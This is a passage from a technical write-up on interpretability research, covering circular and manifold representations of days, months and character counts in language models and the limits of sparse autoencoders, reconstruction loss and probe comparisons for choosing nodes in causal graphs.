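For the intervention, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to a circle. They then moved the point to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. When they placed the point inside or outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on its angle. The plane from the SAE clusters worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to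 the activations. In layer 8 of Mistral, the score of the original answer relative to the new one averaged −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted plane. Lower scores mean a stronger effect.

These results show that the plane tells the rest of the network which day the prompt mentions, but not how the network adds.

### Edge counts for adding days

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and suppose a circuit has to find the day that comes $b$ days after day $a$. With one node per day, let $x_a$ be 1 for the day in the prompt and 0 for the others, and let $y_b$ do the same for the number of days to add. The output node for day $c$ is then

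$$z_c = \sum_{a+b \,\equiv\, c \ (\mathrm{mod}\ 7)} x_a\, y_b$$

Each product is a conjunction, such as "Friday and five days". Every output day has seven of them, which makes 49 in total.

Now place both arguments on circles. Let $\theta = 2\pi/7$, about 51 degrees, and store $a$ as $(\cos a\theta, \sin a\theta)$ and $b$ as $(\cos b\theta, \sin b\theta)$. The addition rules for cosine and sine give the position of the answer:

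$$\cos (a+b)\theta = \cos a\theta \cos b\theta - \sin a\theta \sin b\theta$$

$$\sin (a+b)\theta = \sin a\theta \cos b\theta + \cos a\theta \sin b\theta$$

These rules need only four products. For the day five days after Friday, $a = 4$ and $b = 5$. Friday is at $(-0.901, -0.434)$ and "five days" is at $(-0.223, -0.975)$. The first rule gives $0.201 - 0.423 = -0.222$ and the second gives $0.097 + 0.878 = 0.975$. Up to rounding, that is the position of day 2, Wednesday. Wrapping from Sunday to Monday needs no extra step because the days lie on a circle. The network can pick the answer by scoring each day $c$ with the dot product of its position and the result, which equals $\cos((a+b-c)\theta)$. The right day scores 1 and every other day scores 0.62 or less.

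How much the circle simplifies the graph depends on the calculation. To compute "the next day", a graph with one node per day needs seven edges, one from each day to its successor. On the circle, the same step is a rotation by $\theta$, whose matrix has four entries. Both are simple, and the version with one node per day is arguably easier to read. That version also needs only one edge, from the Friday node, to recognize Friday, as a circuit might do for a fact about Fridays.

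| Calculation | One node per value | Two coordinates as separate nodes | One two-dimensional node per argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number of days | 49 products | 4 products | 1 interaction, containing 4 products |
| Find the next day | 7 edges | 4 edges | 1 edge, containing 4 weights |
| Recognize Friday | 1 edge | 2 edges | 1 edge, containing 2 weights |

Per-input graphs would hide the circle's advantage in the first row. Only one of the 49 products is active on any one prompt, so the graph with one node per day shows a single product, while the graph with circle coordinates shows up to four.

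Even without circles, a circuit doesn't strictly need 49 products. It could convert the day and the number of days to ordinary numbers, add them, and look up the day that corresponds to each of the 13 possible sums. This requires no products, but it introduces a new variable, the sum before wrapping around.

### How Llama adds

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solves "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. There had been good reasons to expect a trigonometric method instead. As *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) recounts, earlier researchers had found that small transformers trained on modular addition learn circular representations of numbers, and had described a "Clock" algorithm that computes with them.

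They searched the residual stream at the prompt's last token for subspaces that carry the starting month and the number of months to add. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either one between prompts changed the answer as predicted more than 95 percent of the time. Right after that MLP, the swaps stopped working cleanly and a subspace for the answer appeared. However, the circle for the answer's day or month doesn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model combines the two inputs.

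The researchers got more direct evidence by swapping activations between tasks. When they moved the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they led to different numbers in the addition prompt, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

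Llama adds using circles whose periods suit base-10 numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8: the circle with period 2 gives a remainder of 0, and the circles with periods 5 and 10 both give 4. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer's MLP, that do this calculation for numbers, hours, days and months, with separate clusters of neurons for different periods. To steer the answer, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, which suggests that other features matter too.

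This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day at its own token, before the model did any addition. So the weekday plane may be a good node at that token but the wrong one at the token where the model adds. The four-product rule may still describe what happens on each number circle, but none of these circles has period 7.

There is also some doubt about whether the weekday circle is a continuous variable. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" move a day toward its neighbors in Mistral. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation around it at constant speed. In layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The change was smoother in layer 28, close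 to the output, which fits the smooth behavior Goodfire saw when steering along a similar curve.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the model explicit clock times. These moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as much as unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a day along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one or two hours. The evidence therefore favors a variable with seven values stored in a plane. The days follow calendar order around the circle, but the points between them don't seem to represent anything.

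### A curve for counting characters

Some variables have far more than seven values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to count the characters since the last newline, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space. It receives only tokens, so none of these quantities is given to it directly.

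In the residual stream, the average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95 percent of their variance. The count therefore does not lie along one direction, even though a linear regression on the residual stream predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Such a curve is a feature manifold, meaning that one number gives the position along it but it bends through several dimensions.

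Their learned dictionary describes the same curve with ten features. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three are active at a time, and mixing them in the right proportions approximates the points in between. In an early layer, removing the subspace that contains the curve hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a newline. Within the six dimensions, replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

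The model compares the count with the width in its attention heads. A head scores how strongly one token should attend to another by taking the dot product of a linear function of the first token's vector and a linear function of the second's. The current token carries the count $i$, and the previous newline carries the line width $k$. The researchers found heads whose weights twist one curve relative to the other so that count $i$ lines up with a width slightly larger than $i$. The score is therefore high when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

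On an idealized circle, the score could be $\cos((i + \varepsilon - k)\theta)$, which peaks when $k = i + \varepsilon$. If the two quantities instead lay along single directions, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they nearly match. Even with circles, a single head isn't enough, because its output is similar for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets $\varepsilon$ together distinguish all the relevant values.

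Later layers represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single linear threshold can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Such a threshold separated the two cases on real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say the features impose a "complexity tax". If ten features describe the count and another ten describe the width, a head that compares them could have 100 pairwise interactions. In terms of the curves, the head performs one twist. The features were still useful. The team first tried working without them, made little progress, and later realized it had been training probes for the wrong quantities. Finding the curve also took a lot of researchers' time, and the team expects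 this to be more difficult for concepts that are harder to measure than a count.

An analyst can also fit a curve that the network doesn't depend on. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that zeroing an idealized helix for the character count in layer 5 had little effect on line breaks within the usual range of widths. Errors grew only for longer lines.

### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

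An SAE can reconstruct a curve well and still describe it badly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can divide a curve, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, among its directions.

- **Shattering:** each direction covers its own part of the curve. There might be seven directions, one per day, with one active at a time.
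- **Compact capture:** a small fixed group of directions acts as coordinates for the whole curve. Because an SAE's values can't be negative, the circle might have four directions (left, right, up and down), with at most two active at once.
- **Dilution:** many directions with overlapping ranges share the curve. There might be 15 of them, several active for each day and each active for several days.

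More formally, an SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ to within an error $\varepsilon$ if there is one small group $S$ of dictionary directions $D_i$ such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, D_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

The group has to be the same for every point, and the definition limits its size.

The researchers tested this on artificial data made from circles, spheres, Möbius strips and other known shapes. Capture worked best when the SAE could use about four directions per input. It shattered the shapes when it could use fewer and diluted them when it could use more. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analyzed the SAEs that explained at least 85 percent of the variance. On average, these SAEs needed far more directions to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold has dimensions, so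 they were in the diluted regime.

Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a 2026 post on the same research, gives the example of temperature. One feature, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the curve, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the two features belong to one scale.

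Dilution complicates a causal graph by adding edges. A circuit that depends on one value of the variable may have edges from several overlapping nodes, and a circuit that depends on the whole variable has edges from all the variable's nodes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dilution may also explain why dictionaries differ between training runs, since many sets of directions can cover the same curve about equally well.

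One remedy is to group the directions after training. Engels and colleagues grouped them by cosine similarity, but directions that cover distant parts of a curve may have low similarity. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together. They used an Ising model, which estimates a coupling between each pair of features after accounting for all the others. A positive coupling means that two features tend to be active together, as in compact capture, and a negative one means that they tend not to be, as in shattering. In a comparison on colors, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

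A larger dictionary might make the problem worse. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of an SAE as a budget. The SAE has $N$ directions and allocates $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which occurs with probability $p_i$, in order to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

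Here $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$. One direction is enough for a simple on-or-off feature, but finer and finer tiles can keep slightly reducing the loss on a circle. If the circle is common enough, adding another tile to it may reduce the total loss more than adding the first direction for a rare feature.

Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of SAE directions used to represent it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE with $N$ directions discovers grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many directions discovers only about five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions discovered only 3 million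 features because a single manifold absorbed so many of the directions.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice, but the available evidence is mostly reassuring. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points that varied in both angle and distance from the origin. The SAEs stopped improving after about two directions per dimension, so they captured the points compactly. Points on GPT-2's weekday circles also vary in distance from the origin. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes covered the counting curve with very similar features, although some split further according to line width.

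### Why the features lie where they do

Superposition explains why a model's features overlap, but in its simplest form it treats their exact arrangement as unimportant. Mendel (2024) argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that this leaves out something essential. A perfect dictionary might list 100 million features and accurately describe when each is active. But if someone used it to build a replacement activation space, placing the features in random, nearly perpendicular directions, the model could not use that space as well as the original. For example, the new space would still represent the days of the week, but no longer in order around a circle.

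Mendel sees three ways to fill the gap. There may be no general theory, only separate explanations for each circle or cluster. A new theory might add to superposition by explaining where the features lie. Or it might replace superposition. Sparse directions could then be a side effect of some deeper structure, just as sentences would form clusters in any space that places similar meanings close together.

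Prieto and colleagues take the second approach. In their autoencoder for words in Wikipedia passages, the reconstruction of word $i$ is

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present, $w_i$ is its direction and $b_i$ is a constant. The sum is the interference from other words, which helps when words that often occur together have overlapping directions. For instance, "December" adds evidence for "Christmas", and the ReLU removes most of the false alarms.

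This also explains the circle of months. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so the correlations between months are cyclic, and the autoencoder reproduced that pattern. This kind of arrangement allows smaller weights. Storing $d$ features separately and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that sum to about $d$, while projecting onto the $m$ main axes of the data requires a sum of only $m$. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 1,000, so a penalty on large weights favors the correlated arrangement. When the researchers gave the autoencoder enough dimensions, the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

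This answers Mendel's main example well, since the order of the months follows from which words occur together. It does less to show whether later layers use that order. To separate the two cases, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which give a number such as a coordinate or a sine. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the inputs to their modular addition network, so the inputs had no correlations to copy, but the network still learned circles. Its accuracy stayed at 94 percent when they kept only the sine and cosine directions and fell to 3 percent when they removed those directions.

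We can't tell from a plot of a circle which case applies. GPT-2's circle of months could be of the first kind, which would fit the model's failure to calculate with months.

The ripples in the counting curve have a similar explanation. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model needs similar representations for neighboring counts and different ones for distant counts. This would be easy with 150 dimensions. With five or six, the best approximation makes similarity fall below zero as the counts move apart and then rise again, which bends the curve into ripples. In terms of features, these ripples are interference, so the curve's shape reflects the limited number of dimensions as well as what the model computes.

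### When several directions should be one node

A group of directions can pass a statistical test without being a variable of the model. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an irreducible feature is based only on the distribution of activations, not on interventions. The groups that Bhalla and colleagues find with an Ising model are also patterns of activity. A better reason to merge directions into one node is that circuits read or write them together, and that this is easier to describe for the whole group than for each direction separately. The twist in the line-breaking heads is a clear example.

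The same group may be better represented by one node in one circuit and by several in another. A circuit that recognizes the weekend from the circle of days can read along the direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday, because they are neighbors. Both days score 0.90 and the next closest, Friday and Monday, score 0.22, so one threshold separates them. Suppose instead that the circuit has to recognize the days a museum is closed, Monday and Thursday. No straight line in the plane separates those two days from the other five, so the circuit needs at least two thresholds. With one node per day, either task takes two edges. With a single two-dimensional node, each task takes one edge, which doesn't show that the museum task needs an extra step.

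Merging nodes always reduces the number of edges in the graph, but it may only move the complexity into the edges that remain. An edge between a node with $d$ dimensions and one with $d'$ dimensions can hold up to $d \times d'$ weights, or 36 for two six-dimensional counting curves. Treating the whole residual stream at each layer as a single node would give a graph with almost no edges that explains nothing, much as a few error nodes can make a graph look small. A fair comparison therefore has to count the weights and products inside each edge, along with any thresholds. By that standard, the circle clearly helps with adding days modulo 7, where it replaces 49 products with four, but it hardly matters for finding the next day.

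Treating the whole 50-dimensional animal space as one node would also give every circuit a single edge, but the graph would no longer show whether a circuit reads "elephant" or "furriness".

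## Reconstruction loss as a criterion

A researcher needs circuits to compare sets of nodes by their number of edges. Someone who has just trained a dictionary usually has no circuits yet, but already knows its reconstruction loss because training minimized it. Reconstruction loss is therefore the most common score for ranking dictionaries.

### Measures of reconstruction

The basic measure is the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ between an activation vector and its reconstruction, averaged over many inputs. Because this depends on the scale of the activations, researchers usually compare it with the error of a trivial guess, the average activation vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the resulting measure as

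$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than the average scores 0.

Squared error treats all directions in activation space alike, although the network may depend heavily on some and ignore others. A second measure therefore puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, runs the rest of the model and records how much its prediction loss rises. Researchers often express the rise as a fraction of the damage done by setting the activations to zero:

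$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dictionary}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The fraction of loss recovered can be misleadingly high, because its baseline, zeroing the residual stream, ruins the model. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when the residual stream is zeroed, and rises to 2.2 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces it. The loss recovered is 98 percent, but a rise of 0.2 could still undo much of the model's training.

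*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter measure, the pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted. The paper's SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million directions, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. Yet GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Researchers also apply this measure to methods that take their nodes from the weights.

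### Why the score needs a sparsity count

A graph whose nodes are the raw neurons gets a perfect score on all these measures because it leaves the activations unchanged, but it explains nothing new. For this reason, researchers report reconstruction together with a measure of sparsity, usually $L_0$, the average number of active entries per token. Improving one tends to worsen the other. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an SAE for a four-layer model had 82 active entries and left about 10 percent of the variance unexplained. A stronger sparsity penalty reduced the active entries to 9 but raised the unexplained variance to 25 percent.

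Researchers usually plot error against $L_0$ and prefer the dictionary with less error at the same $L_0$. This criterion also fails in the extreme case. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active entry but reveal no structure.

Dictionaries of ordinary size can also tie. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that lie along a single direction $v$, using a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Let $k = 2$ and let $u$ be a direction perpendicular to $v$. The dictionary can contain

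$$d_+ = 0.6v + 0.8u, \qquad d_- = 0.6v - 0.8u$$

Suppose a TopK SAE's dictionary contains $0.6v + 0.8u$ and $0.6v - 0.8u$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, along with the negatives of both entries. The two entries add up to $1.2v$, so equal amounts of them rebuild any positive multiple of $v$ exactly, and their negatives rebuild the negative multiples, even though the dictionary never contains $v$ itself. Replacing $u$ with another perpendicular direction gives a different dictionary with the same reconstruction loss, and shrinking the $v$ component makes the two dictionaries almost unrelated. A dictionary containing $v$ would need only one active entry, but a TopK SAE is trained on squared error alone, so using fewer than $k$ entries doesn't lower its loss.

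A dictionary of the true features can even have a higher reconstruction loss than an incorrect one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with only 5 active entries. It learned directions that blended correlated features and reached a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. When only 5 entries can be active, the error is lower if each one covers several features that tend to occur together. With 11 active entries, the SAE learned the true features exactly. The right number is unknown for a real model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active entries.

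Setting the correct $L_0$ does not always lead an SAE to recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE with the correct $L_0$ on synthetic activations built from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

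### Features of the activations and features of the model

These tests assume that the activations are a sum of true features, so that a good enough dictionary would find the model's variables. Critics dispute this, arguing that a dictionary trained on one layer's activations describes the structure of those activations, which may differ from the structure of the model's computation.

Activations can contain patterns that the model never uses. Suppose a model computes some function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and that $(x, y)$ falls on a complicated curve in all the data. The model may treat the inputs as unrelated, but a dictionary will still devote directions to the curve because they reduce reconstruction error.

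The activations can also fail to show what the model does use. Suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations, and the other nine dimensions are by-products of the calculation. The direction that matters can be identified only from the next layer's weights. In a real layer, thousands of such calculations would share the same neurons.

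The critics' clearest example has four kinds of object: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Let red, blue, square and circle be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let the activation for a red square be red + square. One dictionary has entries for the two colors and the two shapes (the factored features). Another has an entry for each of the four combinations (the composed features), with "red square" pointing along $(\text{red} + \text{square})/\sqrt{2}$. Both have four entries and reconstruct every object exactly, so only sparsity separates them.

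The last two columns of the table count edges for two possible models. One has four circuits that each read a color or a shape, and the other has four circuits that each read a combination. The counts leave out interference that a threshold can remove.

| Dictionary | Active entries per object | Sum of their values | Edges if circuits read colors and shapes | Edges if circuits read combinations |
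|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Composed | 1 | 1.41 | 8 | 4 |

The composed dictionary is sparser by either measure, so an SAE should learn it for both models, although it is the right choice only for the second. Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because there is no reconstruction error to trade off against sparsity.

The critics' argument allows that SAEs sometimes learn factored features instead of combinations. If three colors and three shapes are present at once, and every pairing needs its own entry, the composed dictionary has nine active entries and the factored one has six. SAE training would then favor the factored features, even if the model's circuits read combinations. Which dictionary is sparser depends on the data, but different models can use the same data differently.

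### Does the choice of breakdown matter?

Some researchers reply that either breakdown is informative. Someone who finds "red square" and "red circle" in a dictionary learns that the model represents color and shape, and can work out the effect of "red" on a later feature from the effects of the two red entries. Different levels of detail may suit different purposes. On this view, a dictionary is a translation for human readers and needn't copy the model's own divisions.

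Others accept that a direction may reflect only a pattern in the data, but think its downstream effects can reveal this, because changing such a direction should do little to the output. There is some evidence that changing most SAE directions does affect the output. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic set the values of SAE features to zero or doubled them, and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from control perturbations. Changing the features affected the model significantly more than chance would predict.

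The critics answer that both replies would defend the raw neurons equally well. Neurons contain the same information, and one could in principle recover the model's variables by studying how later layers use the neurons. But recovering those variables is what choosing nodes is meant to do, and a method that needs the later computation to find them no longer relies on reconstruction.

One reader objected that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. That is a good reason to use them to find out what a model represents, but it doesn't help much with a causal graph, where the wrong breakdown doubles the edges in the example above and adds far more when there are more colors and shapes. Testing downstream effects doesn't show which breakdown is right either. If the model reads color, zeroing the "red square" entry still changes the output, because the entry contains red.

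### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary has room for more combinations of features. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn the six separate features, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations.

Researchers first noticed a related effect, feature splitting, in a one-layer language model. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, reports that a dictionary with 512 entries had one entry for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three. One responded mainly to letters, one to digits and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary with 16,384 entries had many more base64 entries.

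Splitting improves the score because each narrower direction fits its own inputs more closely, without necessarily increasing the number of active entries. But it also adds nodes, so a circuit that depends only on whether the text is base64 now has three edges instead of one.

Some splits reflect a distinction that the model makes. The entry for digits gave much less weight to another digit as the next token, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token. The researchers conjectured that ever larger dictionaries would approach a list of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize.

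Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by moving their entries into smaller ones. Some entries reduced the error when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others increased the error unless they replaced similar entries, which means they represented the same information in finer detail. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's entries at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". When a larger dictionary has a lower error, we can't tell from the error alone how much of the improvement came from each kind of entry.

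Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines an SAE for the open language model Gemma 2 2B. One entry seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A separate entry for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a "starts with S" component. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

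The sparsity penalty rewards this absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary that keeps the two features separate needs two active entries for it. If the "short" entry also includes the "starts with S" direction, one active entry gives an equally good reconstruction. As with the red square, if the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the sum of the active values falls from 2 to 1.41. But a circuit that uses the first letter now has an edge from the "starts with S" entry and another from each word entry that has absorbed it. With 500 such entries, the global graph has 501 of these edges, although the graph for any one word may show only one.

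Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. They also produced it in a toy model with four features by letting one feature occur only when another did. But training doesn't always produce absorption. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on nested synthetic features, and none merged the features or recovered all of them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature, and about ten times too many entries were active.

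### Random networks and random dictionaries

A useful check on any score is to compute it where there is nothing to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. Another language model could also describe the entries about equally well, particularly in the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Reconstruction was then often far worse, and the descriptions were little better than chance.

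One possible explanation is that text itself is sparse, since any particular word or topic is rare, and a random network largely preserves this structure. An SAE could then find real patterns in the activations of a network that has learned nothing.

In the trained models, however, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The rise in prediction loss is also meaningless for a random network, because its predictions are already very poor. So the study shows that good reconstruction isn't evidence that SAEs have found something learned, but it doesn't show that they find nothing in trained models.

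Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point throughout training. On Gemma 2 2B, these dictionaries explained only about 6 percent less variance than those trained freely. The directions weren't entirely random, since they could still move far enough to pick up a substantial component of something real. But if such a restriction barely affects the score, a good score is little evidence that the directions are right.

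### What each type of SAE assumes

The design of the encoder also influences which features an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions behind different designs in *Projecting Assumptions*. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. An entry can match a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. If a network stored "cool", "warm" and "hot" at three points along a line, no entry could be active for "warm" alone.

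A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries active, so it can separate concepts by their angle. However, $k$ is the same for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. If a concept has more than $k$ dimensions, the SAE reconstructs it poorly.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed both failures on synthetic clusters and found similar limits in small language and vision models. Their encoder, SpaDE, handled both cases better. It measures the distance from an input to learned reference points and lets the number of active entries vary. In a summary for the Kempner Institute, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs, because dictionaries of different types can have similar scores but find different concepts. SpaDE also makes assumptions about the shape of the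 activations, though, so researchers still need to find out what the model's circuits read.

### Training on the model's output

If squared error rewards the wrong things, one remedy is to train the dictionary on what the model does with the reconstruction. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the activations with the SAE's output, run the remaining layers, and minimize

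$$KL(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the model's original distribution over next tokens, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE in place, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The constant $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The model's weights stay fixed. Unlike an ordinary SAE, this one does not need to reconstruct patterns in the activations that have no effect on the output.

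In layer 6 of GPT-2, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active entries per token to keep the rise in prediction loss to about 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. The end-to-end SAE's directions were also less similar to one another, which suggests less splitting.

The drawback is that the model might reach the same output through different computations. Activations in later layers were much further from their original values than with an ordinary SAE, and SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different features. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a version that also penalizes squared error in the later layers. It needed 37 active entries for a slightly smaller rise in loss (0.125), kept later activations about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE did, and learned similar features from different seeds. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

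*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on squared error, then briefly fine-tuned them on a mix of KL divergence and squared error. These SAEs typically matched or beat SAEs trained fully end-to-end. This suggests that training on squared error alone finds most of the directions that matter for the model's output.

End-to-end training therefore improves the choice of what to leave out, but it doesn't help choose between dictionaries that reconstruct the activation exactly. The factored and composed dictionaries both do this, so the KL divergence is zero for both. The choice again depends on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the combinations.

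### The animal and attribute dictionaries

Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes shows the same thing. The animal, attribute and half-strength dictionaries all reconstruct the activation exactly, so each explains all the variance, causes no rise in loss and recovers all the pretraining compute. The table lists their sparsity on the bear, from the four-animal version, alongside the edge counts from the full example.

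| Dictionary | Squared error | Active entries for the bear | Sum of their values | Global edges in the full example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10,100 |
| Attributes | 0 | 2 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 5,010 |
| Both, at half strength | 0 | 3 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 15,110 |

The three dictionaries tie on reconstruction alone. Adding sparsity as a criterion selects the animal dictionary, even though its global graph has twice as many edges as the attribute dictionary's. The attribute dictionary ranks second if sparsity is measured by the number of active entries. If it is measured by the sum of values, which standard SAE training penalizes, second place goes to the half-strength dictionary, which has the most edges of all.

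None of these scores depends on the circuits. If the model had 1,000 attribute circuits instead of 10, the animal dictionary would need a million edges to describe them, but it would still rank first.

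## Agreement with linear probes as a criterion

Reconstruction scores don't depend on what the nodes mean. But researchers already know some of the concepts a model represents, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, so they can check whether each has its own node. They usually do this by comparing the dictionary with linear probes.

### Three ways to compare a dictionary with a probe

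A linear probe gives each activation vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$. The researcher collects texts with and without a concept and fits $w$ and $b$, typically by logistic regression, so that the score separates the two groups. The weights $w$ are a direction in activation space. A simpler way to get a direction, the difference in means, is to take the average activation on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it.

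One way to score a dictionary is to find the dictionary direction $d_j$ closest to the probe:

$$\max_j \frac{w \cdot d_j}{\|w\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

This is a cosine similarity, so a perfect match scores 1. Korznikov and colleagues used the same formula in their synthetic tests, with the known features in place of $w$.

The other two scores use the nodes' activations. Let $T_1$ be the texts with the concept and $T_0$ those without it. For each node $i$, the researcher computes the gap between its average activations on the two sets:

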